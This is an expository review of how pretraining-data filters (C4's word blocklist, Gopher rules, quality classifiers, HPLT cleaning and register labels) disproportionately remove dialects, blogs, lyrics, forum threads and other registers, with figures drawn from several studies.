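A score of zero means pages with the term are removed at the average rate. "Lesbian" and "gay" had the highest scores, followed by other words for sexual orientation, and "European" and "white" had the lowest. These scores rank the terms but are not removal rates.

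To check whether the removals were mistakes, the researchers read 50 of the excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. By that count, most of the sample was material the filter was meant to catch. The margin of error is wide because the sample is small, but if roughly a quarter of these removals were mistakes, the list discarded a lot of ordinary writing about gay and lesbian life.

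### Removal rates by dialect

Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page instead of guessing its author's race, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. They used a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets. The model learned which words go with which population from each tweet's location and US census data on race and ethnicity. For a new text, it gives the probability of each of four dialects, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most likely one.

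| Estimated variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Pages in African American English thus had a relative survival of about 0.63 (58% of them survived, against 92.4% of all pages). They made up 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus, while White-aligned English made up 97.8%. The removal rates imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the word list was applied. The earlier filters, the makeup of the crawl or the dialect model itself could explain why that share was already so small.

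The dialect model was trained on tweets and may work less well on web pages. It may partly be detecting informality, in which case some of the gap in removal rates between dialects reflects how informal the pages are. The same words may also affect both the label and the filter. The blocklist includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a page with that word is probably more likely to be labelled African American English and is certain to be removed. These problems don't change which pages were removed, but they make the 42% less certain as a removal rate for the dialect as a whole.

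### Which sites dominated what remained

Google's patent site contributed the most tokens to C4 of any website, followed by Wikipedia. Eleven of the 25 largest sources were news or magazine publishers, including *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Al Jazeera, and several others were scientific publishers. None of the 25 was a lyrics, recipe or discussion site.

More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and Google had machine-translated them into English. A machine-translated patent easily passes every C4 rule because it is long, fully punctuated and free of obscenities.

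Dodge and colleagues ranked sites only in the finished corpus, so the ranking does not show that the word list put these sites on top. Ranking by tokens also favours sites with long pages.

### Lyrics, forum talk and personal stories

The blocklist's effect on songs probably depends on the genre. *Raply* (2024), which describes a rap generator, reports a corpus of 15,282 songs, of which only 2,225 had no profanity. A rule that removed any song containing a word from the same profanity list would remove about 85% of the corpus. Length doesn't explain this, since the songs average only 426 tokens, about the same as a page in C4. Profanities make up 0.77% of their tokens, about 21 times the rate for American online text, though the two rates come from studies that used different word lists.

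Songs in general are much milder. In the corpus behind *Love Me, Love Me, Say (and Write!) that You Love Me* (2019), about 7% of 715,000 tracks are labelled explicit, and certain genres are heavily overrepresented among the explicit ones. A word list would therefore remove a much larger share of rap than of folk songs or hymns. In C4, the punctuation rule had already deleted most lyrics, so the word list matters more for songs in pipelines that dropped that rule.

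Many people write in a forum thread, and a listed word from any one of them can get the whole page removed. If one post in 50 contains a listed word, a thread of five posts survives 90% of the time and a thread of 30 posts only 55%. The longest threads, which may well be the most useful, are the most likely to be removed. A heavily moderated forum would lose much less.

A plain blog post that passed every rule on form could still be removed for a single word on the blocklist. Personal stories are at risk because of both their subject matter and the way people tell them. An account of childbirth, illness, abuse or coming out can hardly avoid words about bodies and sex, and the clusters on medicine and infant care fit this pattern. People also swear when they are exasperated. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) lists sentences that common blocklists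 would catch, including one by somebody who wants to shout an obscenity after two weeks with the in-laws.

### What developers use now

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. Penedo and colleagues cited the 2021 audit when they decided to identify adult pages by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. In *FLUX*, a domain list removed 0.26% of tokens, and the strictest word match on addresses removed another 0.01%. C4's word blocklist removed 21%, though from a different crawl and at a different stage.

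Filtering by web address doesn't remove medical pages or rap lyrics for the words they contain, but it can miss explicit text on unlisted sites. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found groups of adult spam pages still in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus.

Other developers kept a word list but stopped removing pages for a single listed word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes counting "dirty words" to find adult sites that domain lists had missed. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a filter for a German model that removes a text only if its proportion of profane words is too high. A limit on proportion does not get stricter as a page gets longer, so the transcript of a two-hour interview with one swear word would pass, but many rap lyrics would still fail.

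The one-word rule is still in use. *Fietje* (2024), on a Dutch model, reports removing any document that contains a listed word, and acknowledges that some of the words, such as "zak" (which can mean a bag), also have innocent meanings. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) includes C4's restricted words among its filters.

To find out how common each approach is, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out. Only three models or model families appear under rule-based filtering: T5, Falcon and Gemma. Four appear under toxicity classifiers, which are trained models that score text for abuse, and another four under safety policies that the developers define themselves. For ten, including GPT-4 and Claude, the reports mention no strategy.

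Three is probably too low a count of models that used word lists, because the survey puts Llama 3 under safety policies even though the Llama 3 report describes counting dirty words. However, the survey's rule-based category also includes other hand-written rules, and Falcon's word list applies only to web addresses. The survey's table includes no model newer than 2024, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

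Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on text from an August 2024 crawl. They found sentences that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
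|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removed women's names more often than men's. Part of that gap comes from the filter removing pornography as intended, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The study applied the word lists sentence by sentence, but C4 discards the whole page, so a real C4-style pipeline would lose more. The quality classifiers removed far more text but were poor at removing harmful content. The one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged.

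The five most common matches from C4's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every test sentence named a person, so many of the matches for "dick" were probably men called Dick. A rule that removes any page containing a listed word, regardless of capitalization, would remove a news report that quotes a man called Dick, a recipe for spotted dick, and any chapter of an older Bible translation that uses "ass" to mean a donkey.

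In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge such decisions. The students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed about them, so the figure may be lower for typical flagged text. The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a newer safety model classed as toxic or demeaning. Many of those may be false alarms too, since the students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that such models flagged.

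## AboutMe: the Gopher rules applied to ten million websites

Worked examples like the lemon cake recipe show which pages the Gopher rules would remove, but not how often real pages fail. Lucy and colleagues measured this on 10.3 million websites, grouped by how the owners describe themselves. Personal blogs were among the sites that lost the fewest pages, though one might expect such rules to remove a lot of informal personal writing. The result is still relevant because *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gopher-style rules as common near the start of web pipelines.

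### How the study worked

Many websites have a page where the owners introduce themselves, usually with "about" or "bio" in its address. Lucy and colleagues looked for such pages in 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept those that were probably in English. They also picked one other page at random from each site. They used the about page to tell what kind of site it was and ran the filters on the other page, which averaged about 340 words.

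An algorithm sorted the sites into 50 clusters by the vocabulary of their about pages. Each cluster is labelled with its most representative words, so personal blogs appear as "blog, like, love" and law firms as "law, legal, firm". A second program separated individuals from organisations, using clues such as how often "I" or "we" appeared on the about page. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations.

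The study tested ten filters. Four only check whether a page is in English, and the other six assess quality. One of the quality filters applies 19 Gopher rules at their published thresholds, and the other five score a page by its resemblance to reference texts such as Wikipedia.

### Removal rates under the Gopher rules

The Gopher rules removed about 28% of all pages. The table gives the removal rates for some of the clusters, along with the three groups of rules that pages failed most often. A page can fail more than one group.

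| Type of site | Removed | Failed on length | Failed on repetition | Too few common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 19% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Law | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Writing and books | 21% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Travel | 22% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| All pages | 28% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Food and restaurants | 32% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Photography | 35% | 29% | 16% | 14% |
| Online shops | 40% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
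| Women's fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

Blogs therefore had a relative survival of about 1.12, and women's fashion about 0.73. If these sites were the whole crawl, the rules would increase the share of blogs by about an eighth and cut the share of fashion sites by more than a quarter.

Lucy and colleagues list only the ten most and ten least filtered clusters. Music, religion and news are on neither list, so their removal rates must be between 22% and 32%, and their relative survival between about 0.94 and 1.08. The rules therefore removed a smaller share of pages from blogs than from news sites.

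### Why blogs passed and shops failed

Length was the most common reason for removal in every cluster in the table. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues report that length filtering was also the largest step, removing 40% of the documents.

Subtracting the length failure rate from the total failure rate leaves the pages that were an acceptable length but failed another rule. Among pages that passed on length, about 21% failed another rule in the fashion cluster, compared with 19% for online shops, 11% for food, 8% for photography and 7% for blogs. Photography sites lost many pages because they were short, but their longer pages passed the other rules nearly as often as those of blogs. Shops also lost many of their longer pages.

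These differences fit the way the pages are written. A product page may consist of a name, a price, a list of sizes and a few buttons, with hardly any words like "the" or "of". A blog post usually has several paragraphs of continuous prose, which easily meet Gopher's minimums of 50 words and two of its eight common words. When Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from heavily filtered clusters, they found lists of product names and specifications. Much of the original content was probably pictures, which text extraction leaves out.

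The remaining rules mattered much less. The rule on words without letters affected 3.5% of pages, the ellipsis rule 1.1%, the rule on mean word length 0.9% and the symbol rule 0.1%. Only about one page in 2,500 failed the bullet-point rule, so that rule is unlikely to be an important cause of lost recipes.

### Individuals and organisations

The Gopher rules removed slightly more of organisations' pages than individuals', 28.3% against 25.9%. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford professional editors. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more "words" that contained no letters and fewer of the common words that Gopher requires. Part of the gap arises because most shops are organisations, but organisations also lost more pages than individuals with sites on the same topic.

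Two rules did affect individuals more. About 1.36% of individuals' pages failed the ellipsis rule, compared with 0.99% of organisations' pages, and 0.20% failed the symbol rule, compared with 0.11%. Individuals may punctuate more casually, which would explain the difference, but both rules remove too few pages to change the overall result.

The gap between individuals and organisations is small compared with the gaps between occupations. Among individuals' sites, the rules removed 16% of pages from those of people who call themselves counsellors or hypnotherapists, but 38% for illustrators and 42% for jewellery designers. Counsellors probably have to explain their services in prose, while illustrators can rely mostly on pictures. The amount of continuous text on a site seems to matter more than whether its owner is an individual or an organisation.

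### Filters based on reference texts

Four of the five filters based on reference texts are classifiers, and the fifth measures perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the filters' scores, a mild one that removes the 10% of pages with the lowest scores and a strict one that keeps only the 10% with the highest. The mild cut-off therefore removes an average of 10% of pages by design, whereas the Gopher rules removed 28%.

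The removal rates for the two kinds of filter can't be compared directly because their averages differ. Under the mild cut-off, the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 21% of blog pages, about twice its average rate. The Gopher rules removed 19%, only about two thirds of their average. Blogs therefore had a relative survival of about 0.88 under the classifier and 1.12 under the Gopher rules.

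| Reference texts | Blog pages removed, mild cut-off | Blog pages kept, strict cut-off | News pages kept, strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | 21% | 14% or less | 28% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 16% | 18% | 32% |
| Wikipedia, classifier | 13% or less | 14% or less | 17% |
| Wikipedia, perplexity | 12% or less | 15% or less | 15% or less |

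The study lists only the ten highest rates for each filter and cut-off, so the entries with "or less" are upper limits. The first three classifiers removed blogs at well above the average rate under the mild cut-off, and the one trained on pages cited by Wikipedia removed a larger share of blogs than of any other cluster. The same three kept news pages at about three times the average rate under the strict cut-off.

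Two of those three also kept more blogs than average under the strict cut-off. With the classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, the mild cut-off slightly reduced blogs' share of the sample, but the strict one raised it from 1.7% to 3.2% and raised the share of news from 1.4% to 4.5%. Blogs were overrepresented among both the worst and the best scores, so a developer's choice of threshold could decide whether they gained or lost share. The blog cluster may well contain both polished essays and chatty diaries.

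Personal sites' scores varied with their owners' occupations and social roles. The classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia removed 25% of pages from the sites of self-described quilters and 24% from those of crafters under the mild cut-off. The classifier trained on Wikipedia itself removed 19% of pages from the sites of people who call themselves "mommy". At the other extreme, the classifier with the mixed reference set kept 38% of pages from correspondents' sites under the strict cut-off.

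These classifiers did not favour organisations overall, though. Under the strict cut-off, the classifier with the mixed reference set kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. The low scores for blogs therefore do not extend to individuals' pages in general.

### Why the classifiers favoured news

The classifiers come from an earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and examined its reference texts. Some of these texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. News organisations dominated the collection, with the BBC and *The Guardian* each supplying about 1.5% of the documents, so a classifier trained to recognise such pages will give news a high score. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium were also among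 the most common sources, which may be why some blogs scored so well.

Gururangan and colleagues then ran the filter on articles from US high-school newspapers, which generally scored lower than professional news. They used a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Doubling the length raised an article's score by about 9 percentage points, and using a first- or second-person pronoun lowered it by about 5. Subject had a larger effect. An article about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

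The Gopher rules don't test for pronouns, so a first-person blog post can pass them and still get a lower score from a classifier. The regression covered only student opinion pieces, so the size of the effect may differ for blogs.

Lucy and colleagues ran a similar regression on their own scores, controlling for page length, region and whether the site belonged to an individual. The classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave blogs the lowest scores of all the clusters. News scored much higher than blogs but lower than film, music and research, which Wikipedia covers extensively.

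A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its reference texts. The perplexity filter and one of the classifiers both used Wikipedia as a reference, but their average scores for the 50 clusters had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with those of a filter for detecting English.

### Topics are not registers

The clusters come from the about pages, so they describe a site's topic and not the register of the page that the researchers tested. A random page from a band's site might have lyrics, tour dates or a biography, and one from a church's site might have a sermon, service times or directions to the car park. The food cluster includes restaurants, whose short pages of opening hours may explain much of its 32%, and a recipe blog could be in either the food cluster or the blog cluster. The rates for music, religion and food are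 therefore poor estimates for songs, sermons and recipes.

The blog cluster matches its register better, since most pages on a personal blog are probably posts. A random page could still be a contact form or a list of archived posts.

Forum threads are almost absent from the study because it took only the about page from each site. A forum with a million threads counts the same as a blog with ten posts, and a forum without an about page isn't counted. The study's rates are averages over websites. Large sites contribute many more pages to a crawl, so a developer who filters one could see quite different rates.

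In the regressions, topic, length, region and type of owner together explained at most 12% of the variation in any quality filter's scores. The rest came from differences that the study did not measure, which could include register.

Deas, Vente and colleagues came closer to comparing registers in *Data Caricatures* (2025). They ran 16 trained filters for language, toxicity and quality on conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets in African American Language, which Dodge and colleagues call African American English. Eleven filters gave the transcripts the highest average score, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics.

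Length can't explain the low scores for lyrics, because the lyrics were by far the longest of the three. If these filters also score longer texts higher, as the classifiers in the school-newspaper study did, their length should have helped. Higher average scores don't translate directly into survival rates, and the results may not hold for other song genres. The transcripts came from a research collection, and Deas and colleagues merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, so raw captions from the web would probably do worse.

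### Filters on their own and in a cascade

Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately but acknowledge that developers combine them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that three heuristic filters, each applied alone, left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the tokens. If they acted independently, all three together would leave about 6%. A reproduction of the RefinedWeb rules, which includes those three and several others, left 13%, so the filters must have removed much of the same text.

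The same uncertainty applies to blogs. Suppose a developer applied the Gopher rules and then the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia, and each removed the same pages as in the study. If the removals were independent, 64% of blog pages and 65% of all pages would survive, so the two filters' effects on blogs would almost cancel out. But the survival rate for blog pages could be anywhere from 60%, if the removals didn't overlap, to 79%, if they overlapped completely. For all pages, the range is 62% to 72%. The published rates therefore don't show whether blogs would gain or lose share.

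## HPLT: a web corpus labelled by register and published before and after cleaning

AboutMe sorted pages by the subject of the website, so its removal rates are not rates for registers. A large European web corpus from the academic consortium HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies) comes closer, because the consortium labels its pages by register and published the second version both before and after cleaning. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe this version, HPLT v2, in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. Their register table for English has a single column of percentages, so it can't show what the cleaning changed, but anyone with both versions could work that out.

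### How the classifier labels a page

The labels come from a classifier that Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. It uses a simplified form of the CORE scheme, with nine main registers and 16 finer classes within them. Only the finer classes separate personal stories from news, and sermons from reviews.

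| Kind of writing | Main register | Finer class |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | Lyrical | None |
| Recipes | How-to or instructions | Recipe |
| Forum threads | Interactive discussion | None |
| Transcripts | Spoken | Interview |
| Sermons | Opinion | Denominational religious blog or sermon |
| Personal stories | Narrative | Narrative blog |
| News | Narrative | News report |
| Explanatory prose | Informational description | Encyclopedia article and four others |

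Religious text is still spread across the scheme's labels. A chapter of scripture is not a sermon, and a hymn could well count as Lyrical. When Myntti, Repo and colleagues (2024) labelled a million web pages for *Intersecting Register and Genre*, they found religious poetry among the Lyrical ones.

Henriksson and colleagues took XLM-R Large, a 561-million-parameter language model already trained on text in 100 languages, and trained it further on hand-labelled web pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. There were 47,853 pages in English and 2,763 in Turkish, the smallest of the five sets. They used small sets in another 11 languages only for testing.

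The classifier gives each page a separate probability for every label. Burchell and colleagues counted a label as present if its probability was at least 0.4, so a page can have one label, several or none. For example, a page with probabilities of 0.7 for Narrative and 0.5 for How-to gets both labels. They also published the probabilities, so other researchers can choose a different threshold.

XLM-R can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the classifier uses only the beginning of each page. The median English page in the training collection has about 800 tokens, so most English pages are cut short. Henriksson and colleagues give the example of a Swedish page that opens with the writer's breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. A short page like that can get a label for each part, but if the story ran to 600 tokens, the classifier would not reach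 the recipe.

### How accurate the labels are

Accuracy here is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the classifier finds). The micro-averaged score pools all labels, so common registers dominate it. Its mean was 77% on the five training languages, of which English was lowest at 72%. On the 11 other languages the mean was 66%, ranging from 51% for Japanese to 82% for Urdu. The macro-averaged score, which gives each class equal weight, was 71% for the five training languages.

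Larger models and longer inputs barely improved these scores. Henriksson and colleagues therefore used a program to find pages with doubtful labels, which made up about 24% of the collection. The classifier scored 42% on these pages and 89% on the rest. Many of the errors thus seem to come from pages that people would also find hard to label, although some doubtful pages are probably hard only for the classifier.

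Scores for individual registers are available for a closely related classifier. Myntti, Repo and colleagues trained it only on English and also used a threshold of 0.4.

| Class | F1 | Test pages with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | 0.89 | 135 |
| Interactive discussion | 0.85 | 686 |
| News report | 0.81 | 2,359 |
| Recipe | 0.81 | 37 |
| Religious blog or sermon | 0.73 | 157 |
| Spoken | 0.70 | 146 |
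| Narrative blog | 0.67 | 722 |

Songs and poems are the easiest class in this table, and personal blogs are the hardest. The recipe score is based on only 37 pages, so it could easily be several points too high or too low.

A classifier with a high F1 can still miscount a rare register. In the English part of HPLT v2, 0.5% of pages have Lyrical as their only main label and 18.1% have Narrative. A million pages would include 5,000 labelled Lyrical and 181,000 labelled Narrative. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of the narrative pages as Lyrical, about 1,800 of the 5,000 Lyrical pages would be errors. At 2%, about 3,600 would be errors, leaving fewer than 1,400 real songs and poems. The rate can't be as high as 3%, because the errors would then exceed 5,000.

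The test results suggest a smaller but still serious problem. If precision and recall for Lyrical were equal, the classifier would have mislabelled about 14 of the roughly 9,500 other pages in the test set as Lyrical, or 0.15%. At the same rate, a million pages would include about 1,500 false Lyrical labels, three in ten of all Lyrical labels. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from one classifier and collection to another. It still shows how a classifier that scores 0.89 can produce a much less reliable count when the register is rarer than it was in the test.

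### What extraction leaves out

HPLT v2 draws on 4.5 petabytes of crawls, mostly from the Internet Archive and the rest from Common Crawl. Like Penedo and colleagues, Burchell and colleagues extracted the text with trafilatura. They switched off its options for including readers' comments and tables. They also decided against a simpler backup method for pages where the main one failed, because it left most of the boilerplate in place, and accepted losing some documents to get cleaner text.

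Leaving out comments mainly risks losing discussion. Much online discussion takes place below news stories and blog posts, where this setting is likely to remove it. A forum thread may survive if trafilatura recognises its posts as the main text, and Interactive discussion is still the only main label on 6.5% of English pages.

Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala's *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation* (2025) gives some idea of how much discussion there is in such places. They split CORE pages wherever the register seemed to change. Interactive discussion made up 7.6% of the whole pages but 11.0% of the segments, because the method separated comments from the articles above them. With about one and a half times as many segments as pages, the number of discussion texts rose from about 2,900 to 6,300.

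Some of those segments may be parts of the same thread, so there may be fewer comment sections than segments. Still, comment sections on non-forum pages may contain about as many stretches of discussion as there are forum pages. A register label for the whole page would miss most of these discussions, even if extraction kept their text.

The table setting could affect several registers. Some recipe sites put ingredients in a table, and some interviews have questions in one column and answers in the other. Older forum software often laid out whole threads in tables, and HPLT's crawls go back to 2012. Comparing the two published versions would not reveal any of these losses, because extraction came before both.

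### Deduplication and the cleaning rules

After extraction, Burchell and colleagues dropped pages whose language label had a probability below 0.5 and removed near-duplicates within each crawl. These steps produced the "deduplicated" version. Copies of popular lyrics and well-known prayers are at risk of removal at this stage, as they are under C4's rule on duplicates, but one copy of each text should remain in each crawl.

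The "cleaned" version leaves out further pages. Some are missing because the website's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect, did not allow it, and others because their address is on a list of adult sites. Three rules concern the text itself. They remove a page if

- its document score is below 5,
- it has fewer than 500 characters, or
- its segments, which are roughly its lines, average fewer than five words.

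Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) explain in *HPLT 3.0*, the report on the next version, that the document score combines several older kinds of rule, including statistics on length, signs of oddity and the mix of languages within a page. A bilingual song or a sermon with long Hebrew quotations might therefore lose points, depending on the details of the formula.

In Oepen and colleagues' tests on Spanish, models trained on the lowest-scoring pages did clearly worse than models trained on a random sample. Models trained on the highest-scoring pages did not do clearly better than those trained on the random sample, possibly because the high-scoring pages were too similar to one another. So the score seems more useful for finding bad pages than for choosing between acceptable ones.

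HPLT's 500-character minimum is stricter than Gopher's 50-word minimum. English text in HPLT v2 averages about six characters per word, counting spaces, so 500 characters are about 84 words. A 60-word anecdote would pass Gopher's rule but fail HPLT's. Short forum threads and short poems are probably most at risk of removal.

The rule on words per line can remove text with very short lines. A song with four words to a line fails, as does an ingredient list on its own. The lemon cake recipe passes because its long steps raise the average to seven words per line. Captions with timestamps are also more likely to fail, because each timestamp counts as a line of one word.

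The table applies the length and line rules to some of the invented samples from the earlier comparison. It leaves out the document score, which could still remove any of these samples.

| Sample | Characters | Words per line | HPLT's two rules | Gopher rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song with the chorus printed twice | 560 | 6 | Keep | Remove |
| Same song with the chorus printed once | About 450 | 5.7 | Remove | Keep |
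| Lemon cake recipe | About 750 | 6.9 | Keep | Keep |
| Long captions with timestamps | Over 500 | 4 | Remove | Keep |
| Interview with names on separate lines | 4,240 | About 18 | Keep | Remove |
| Question with two short replies | About 260 | About 15 | Remove | Remove |
| Litany with a repeated response | 1,680 | About 10 | Keep | Remove |

Gopher's and HPLT's rules give opposite results for five of the seven samples. Gopher's repetition rules remove the version of the song that prints its chorus twice, while HPLT's length rule keeps that version and removes the shorter one that avoids repetition. HPLT also keeps the interview and the litany because neither of its rules counts repeated lines. How much of a register one pipeline removes is therefore a poor guide to how much another removes, even when both use simple rules.

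The cleaning seems to improve scores on standard tests. Burchell and colleagues trained English models on each version, and those trained on the cleaned text scored considerably higher, about level with models trained on FineWeb. But average scores can rise even when cleaning removes much of a small register. Songs make up only 0.5% of pages, so they could all disappear with little effect on a test of science questions or everyday reasoning.

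### The English register table

Burchell and colleagues report the following shares for English. They appear to be shares of documents, since the classifier labels whole documents.

| Main register | Share |
|---|---|
| Informational description | 27.1% |
| Narrative | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion (mostly advertising and sales pages) | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 5.4% |
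| Machine-translated text | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 0.2% |
| Several labels | 23.6% |
| No label | 2.5% |

The nine register rows count only pages with a single main label. Nearly a quarter of the pages have several main labels, and these probably include many recipe blogs and lyrics pages with commentary. The 0.5% for Lyrical is therefore not the share of all pages that contain lyrics.

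Narrative is a poor proxy for personal stories because it is mostly news. In the deduplicated English text, Myntti and colleagues counted about 545 billion tokens of Narrative and about 404 billion in its news subclass, though some of the news pages may also have other labels. They found more tokens of Spoken text (32 billion) than of Lyrical text (20 billion), although the table has fewer than half as many Spoken pages as Lyrical ones.

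It is not clear whether the table describes English before or after cleaning. Its caption refers only to the HPLT v2 English dataset, and the accompanying text describes labelling the entire corpus. But other figures given without a version in the paper seem to describe the cleaned one. For example, the appendix lists 4.4 billion English documents. Oepen and colleagues give the same figure for HPLT v2, along with 6.1 billion documents in other languages. The total, 10.5 billion, is half the 21 billion that Burchell and colleagues report for the deduplicated version.

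The register table therefore more likely describes the cleaned version. If so, songs and transcripts make up 0.5% and 0.2% of the corpus after filtering, and their shares before filtering are unknown.

Comparing the table with CORE would not fill this gap. Lyrical and Spoken pages make up a much larger share of CORE than of HPLT v2, but CORE's pages came from Google searches for common three-word phrases, while a crawl picks up many more commercial pages and legal notices. Songs could therefore make up a smaller share of HPLT v2 even if no filter had removed any.

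An older corpus has the same limitation. In *Towards better structured and less noisy Web data*, Laippala, Salmela and colleagues (2022) describe cleaning and labelling part of OSCAR, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Cleaning reduced the English part from 304 million texts to 214 million, of which 164,105 (about 0.08%) were labelled Lyrical. They report register shares only for the cleaned text, so the number of songs among the 90 million removed texts is unknown.

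Laippala and colleagues removed texts in which more than 7.5% of characters were digits. The invented captions would fail this rule, because a timestamp such as "00:04:12" puts six digits in every 43 characters, or 14%. Such details could explain part of the difference between the two corpora's Lyrical and Spoken shares, but the corpora's classifiers and crawls also differ.

### How to calculate survival from the two versions

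Cleaning HPLT v2 removed pages but did not change the text of those it kept, except to repair character encoding. The cleaned version is therefore a subset of the deduplicated one, and a page should have the same register label in both. A researcher could calculate each register's survival rates by counting its pages and words in the two versions.

A random sample would be enough for this. If 0.5% of pages are Lyrical, a million deduplicated pages would contain about 5,000 of them. With a survival rate near 50%, the margin of error from sampling would be about 1.4 percentage points for Lyrical pages and about 2.2 points for the roughly 2,000 Spoken pages.

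The published totals give a rough baseline. Across all languages, cleaning removed half of the documents but reduced the corpus only from 21 to 15 terabytes, so the removed pages were on average about 40% as long as the ones that stayed. English seems to have lost less. It makes up 44% of the 7.6 trillion words in the deduplicated version, or about 3.3 trillion, and 2.9 trillion remain in what appears to be the cleaned version. That would mean about 86% of English words survived. Against that baseline, a register that kept 60% of its words would have a relative survival of about 0.7.

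Wrong labels would distort the result. Suppose that 5,000 pages are labelled Lyrical, but only 3,500 are songs and poems and the other 1,500 are ordinary prose. If 20% of the songs and poems and 60% of the prose survive cleaning, 700 pages of songs and poems and 900 pages of prose remain. The survival rate for songs and poems would then appear to be 32% instead of 20%.

Readers could correct this by hand-checking samples of both the kept and the removed pages. In the example, they would find that 44% of the kept pages and 82% of the removed ones were real lyrics. Applied to the totals, those percentages give 700 lyrics kept and 2,800 removed, so the true share kept is 20%. The readers could also judge whether each removed page was worth keeping. They would need to check some pages without the Lyrical label too, in case the classifier tends to miss songs that are unusually likely to be removed.

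The researcher could also test each rule separately on the deduplicated pages, since length and words per line are easy to compute from the text and the code for the document score is public. The researcher would need to separate out the pages removed because of robots.txt. If a large lyrics site had barred crawlers, its songs would be missing whatever their line length or punctuation.

The comparison would still begin only after extraction and deduplication. Oepen and colleagues have announced HPLT 4.0, which is to include the documents from before deduplication, labelling and filtering. A researcher could then run the register classifier on a sample of those documents and measure the effect of deduplication too.

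### What changed in HPLT 3.0

HPLT 3.0 has about 30 trillion tokens and register labels for 104 languages. Narrative tends to be the most common register, mostly because of news reports. In the larger European languages, Informational persuasion often equals or exceeds it, mainly because of pages that describe something for sale.

In HPLT v2, the most frequent finer classes were instead narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. Oepen and colleagues think the likely reason is a change in deduplication. HPLT v2 removed duplicates only within each crawl, while HPLT 3.0 removed them across all crawls in every language except English, Russian and Chinese.

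Pages that stay online for years lose the most copies when duplicates are removed across crawls. An encyclopedia article that hardly changed could appear in all 12 of the full Common Crawl snapshots in HPLT v2, while a news report might appear in only one. Keeping one copy of each reduces the article's share relative to the report by a factor of 12. The number of HPLT datasets that took at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven.

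Old blog posts, song lyrics and scripture are probably like the encyclopedia article, and product pages more like the news report. If so, a smaller share of blogs would mean fewer repeated copies, but not necessarily fewer stories. But HPLT 3.0 also used almost five times as much Common Crawl data, new extraction settings and a retrained classifier, so deduplication may not explain the whole shift.

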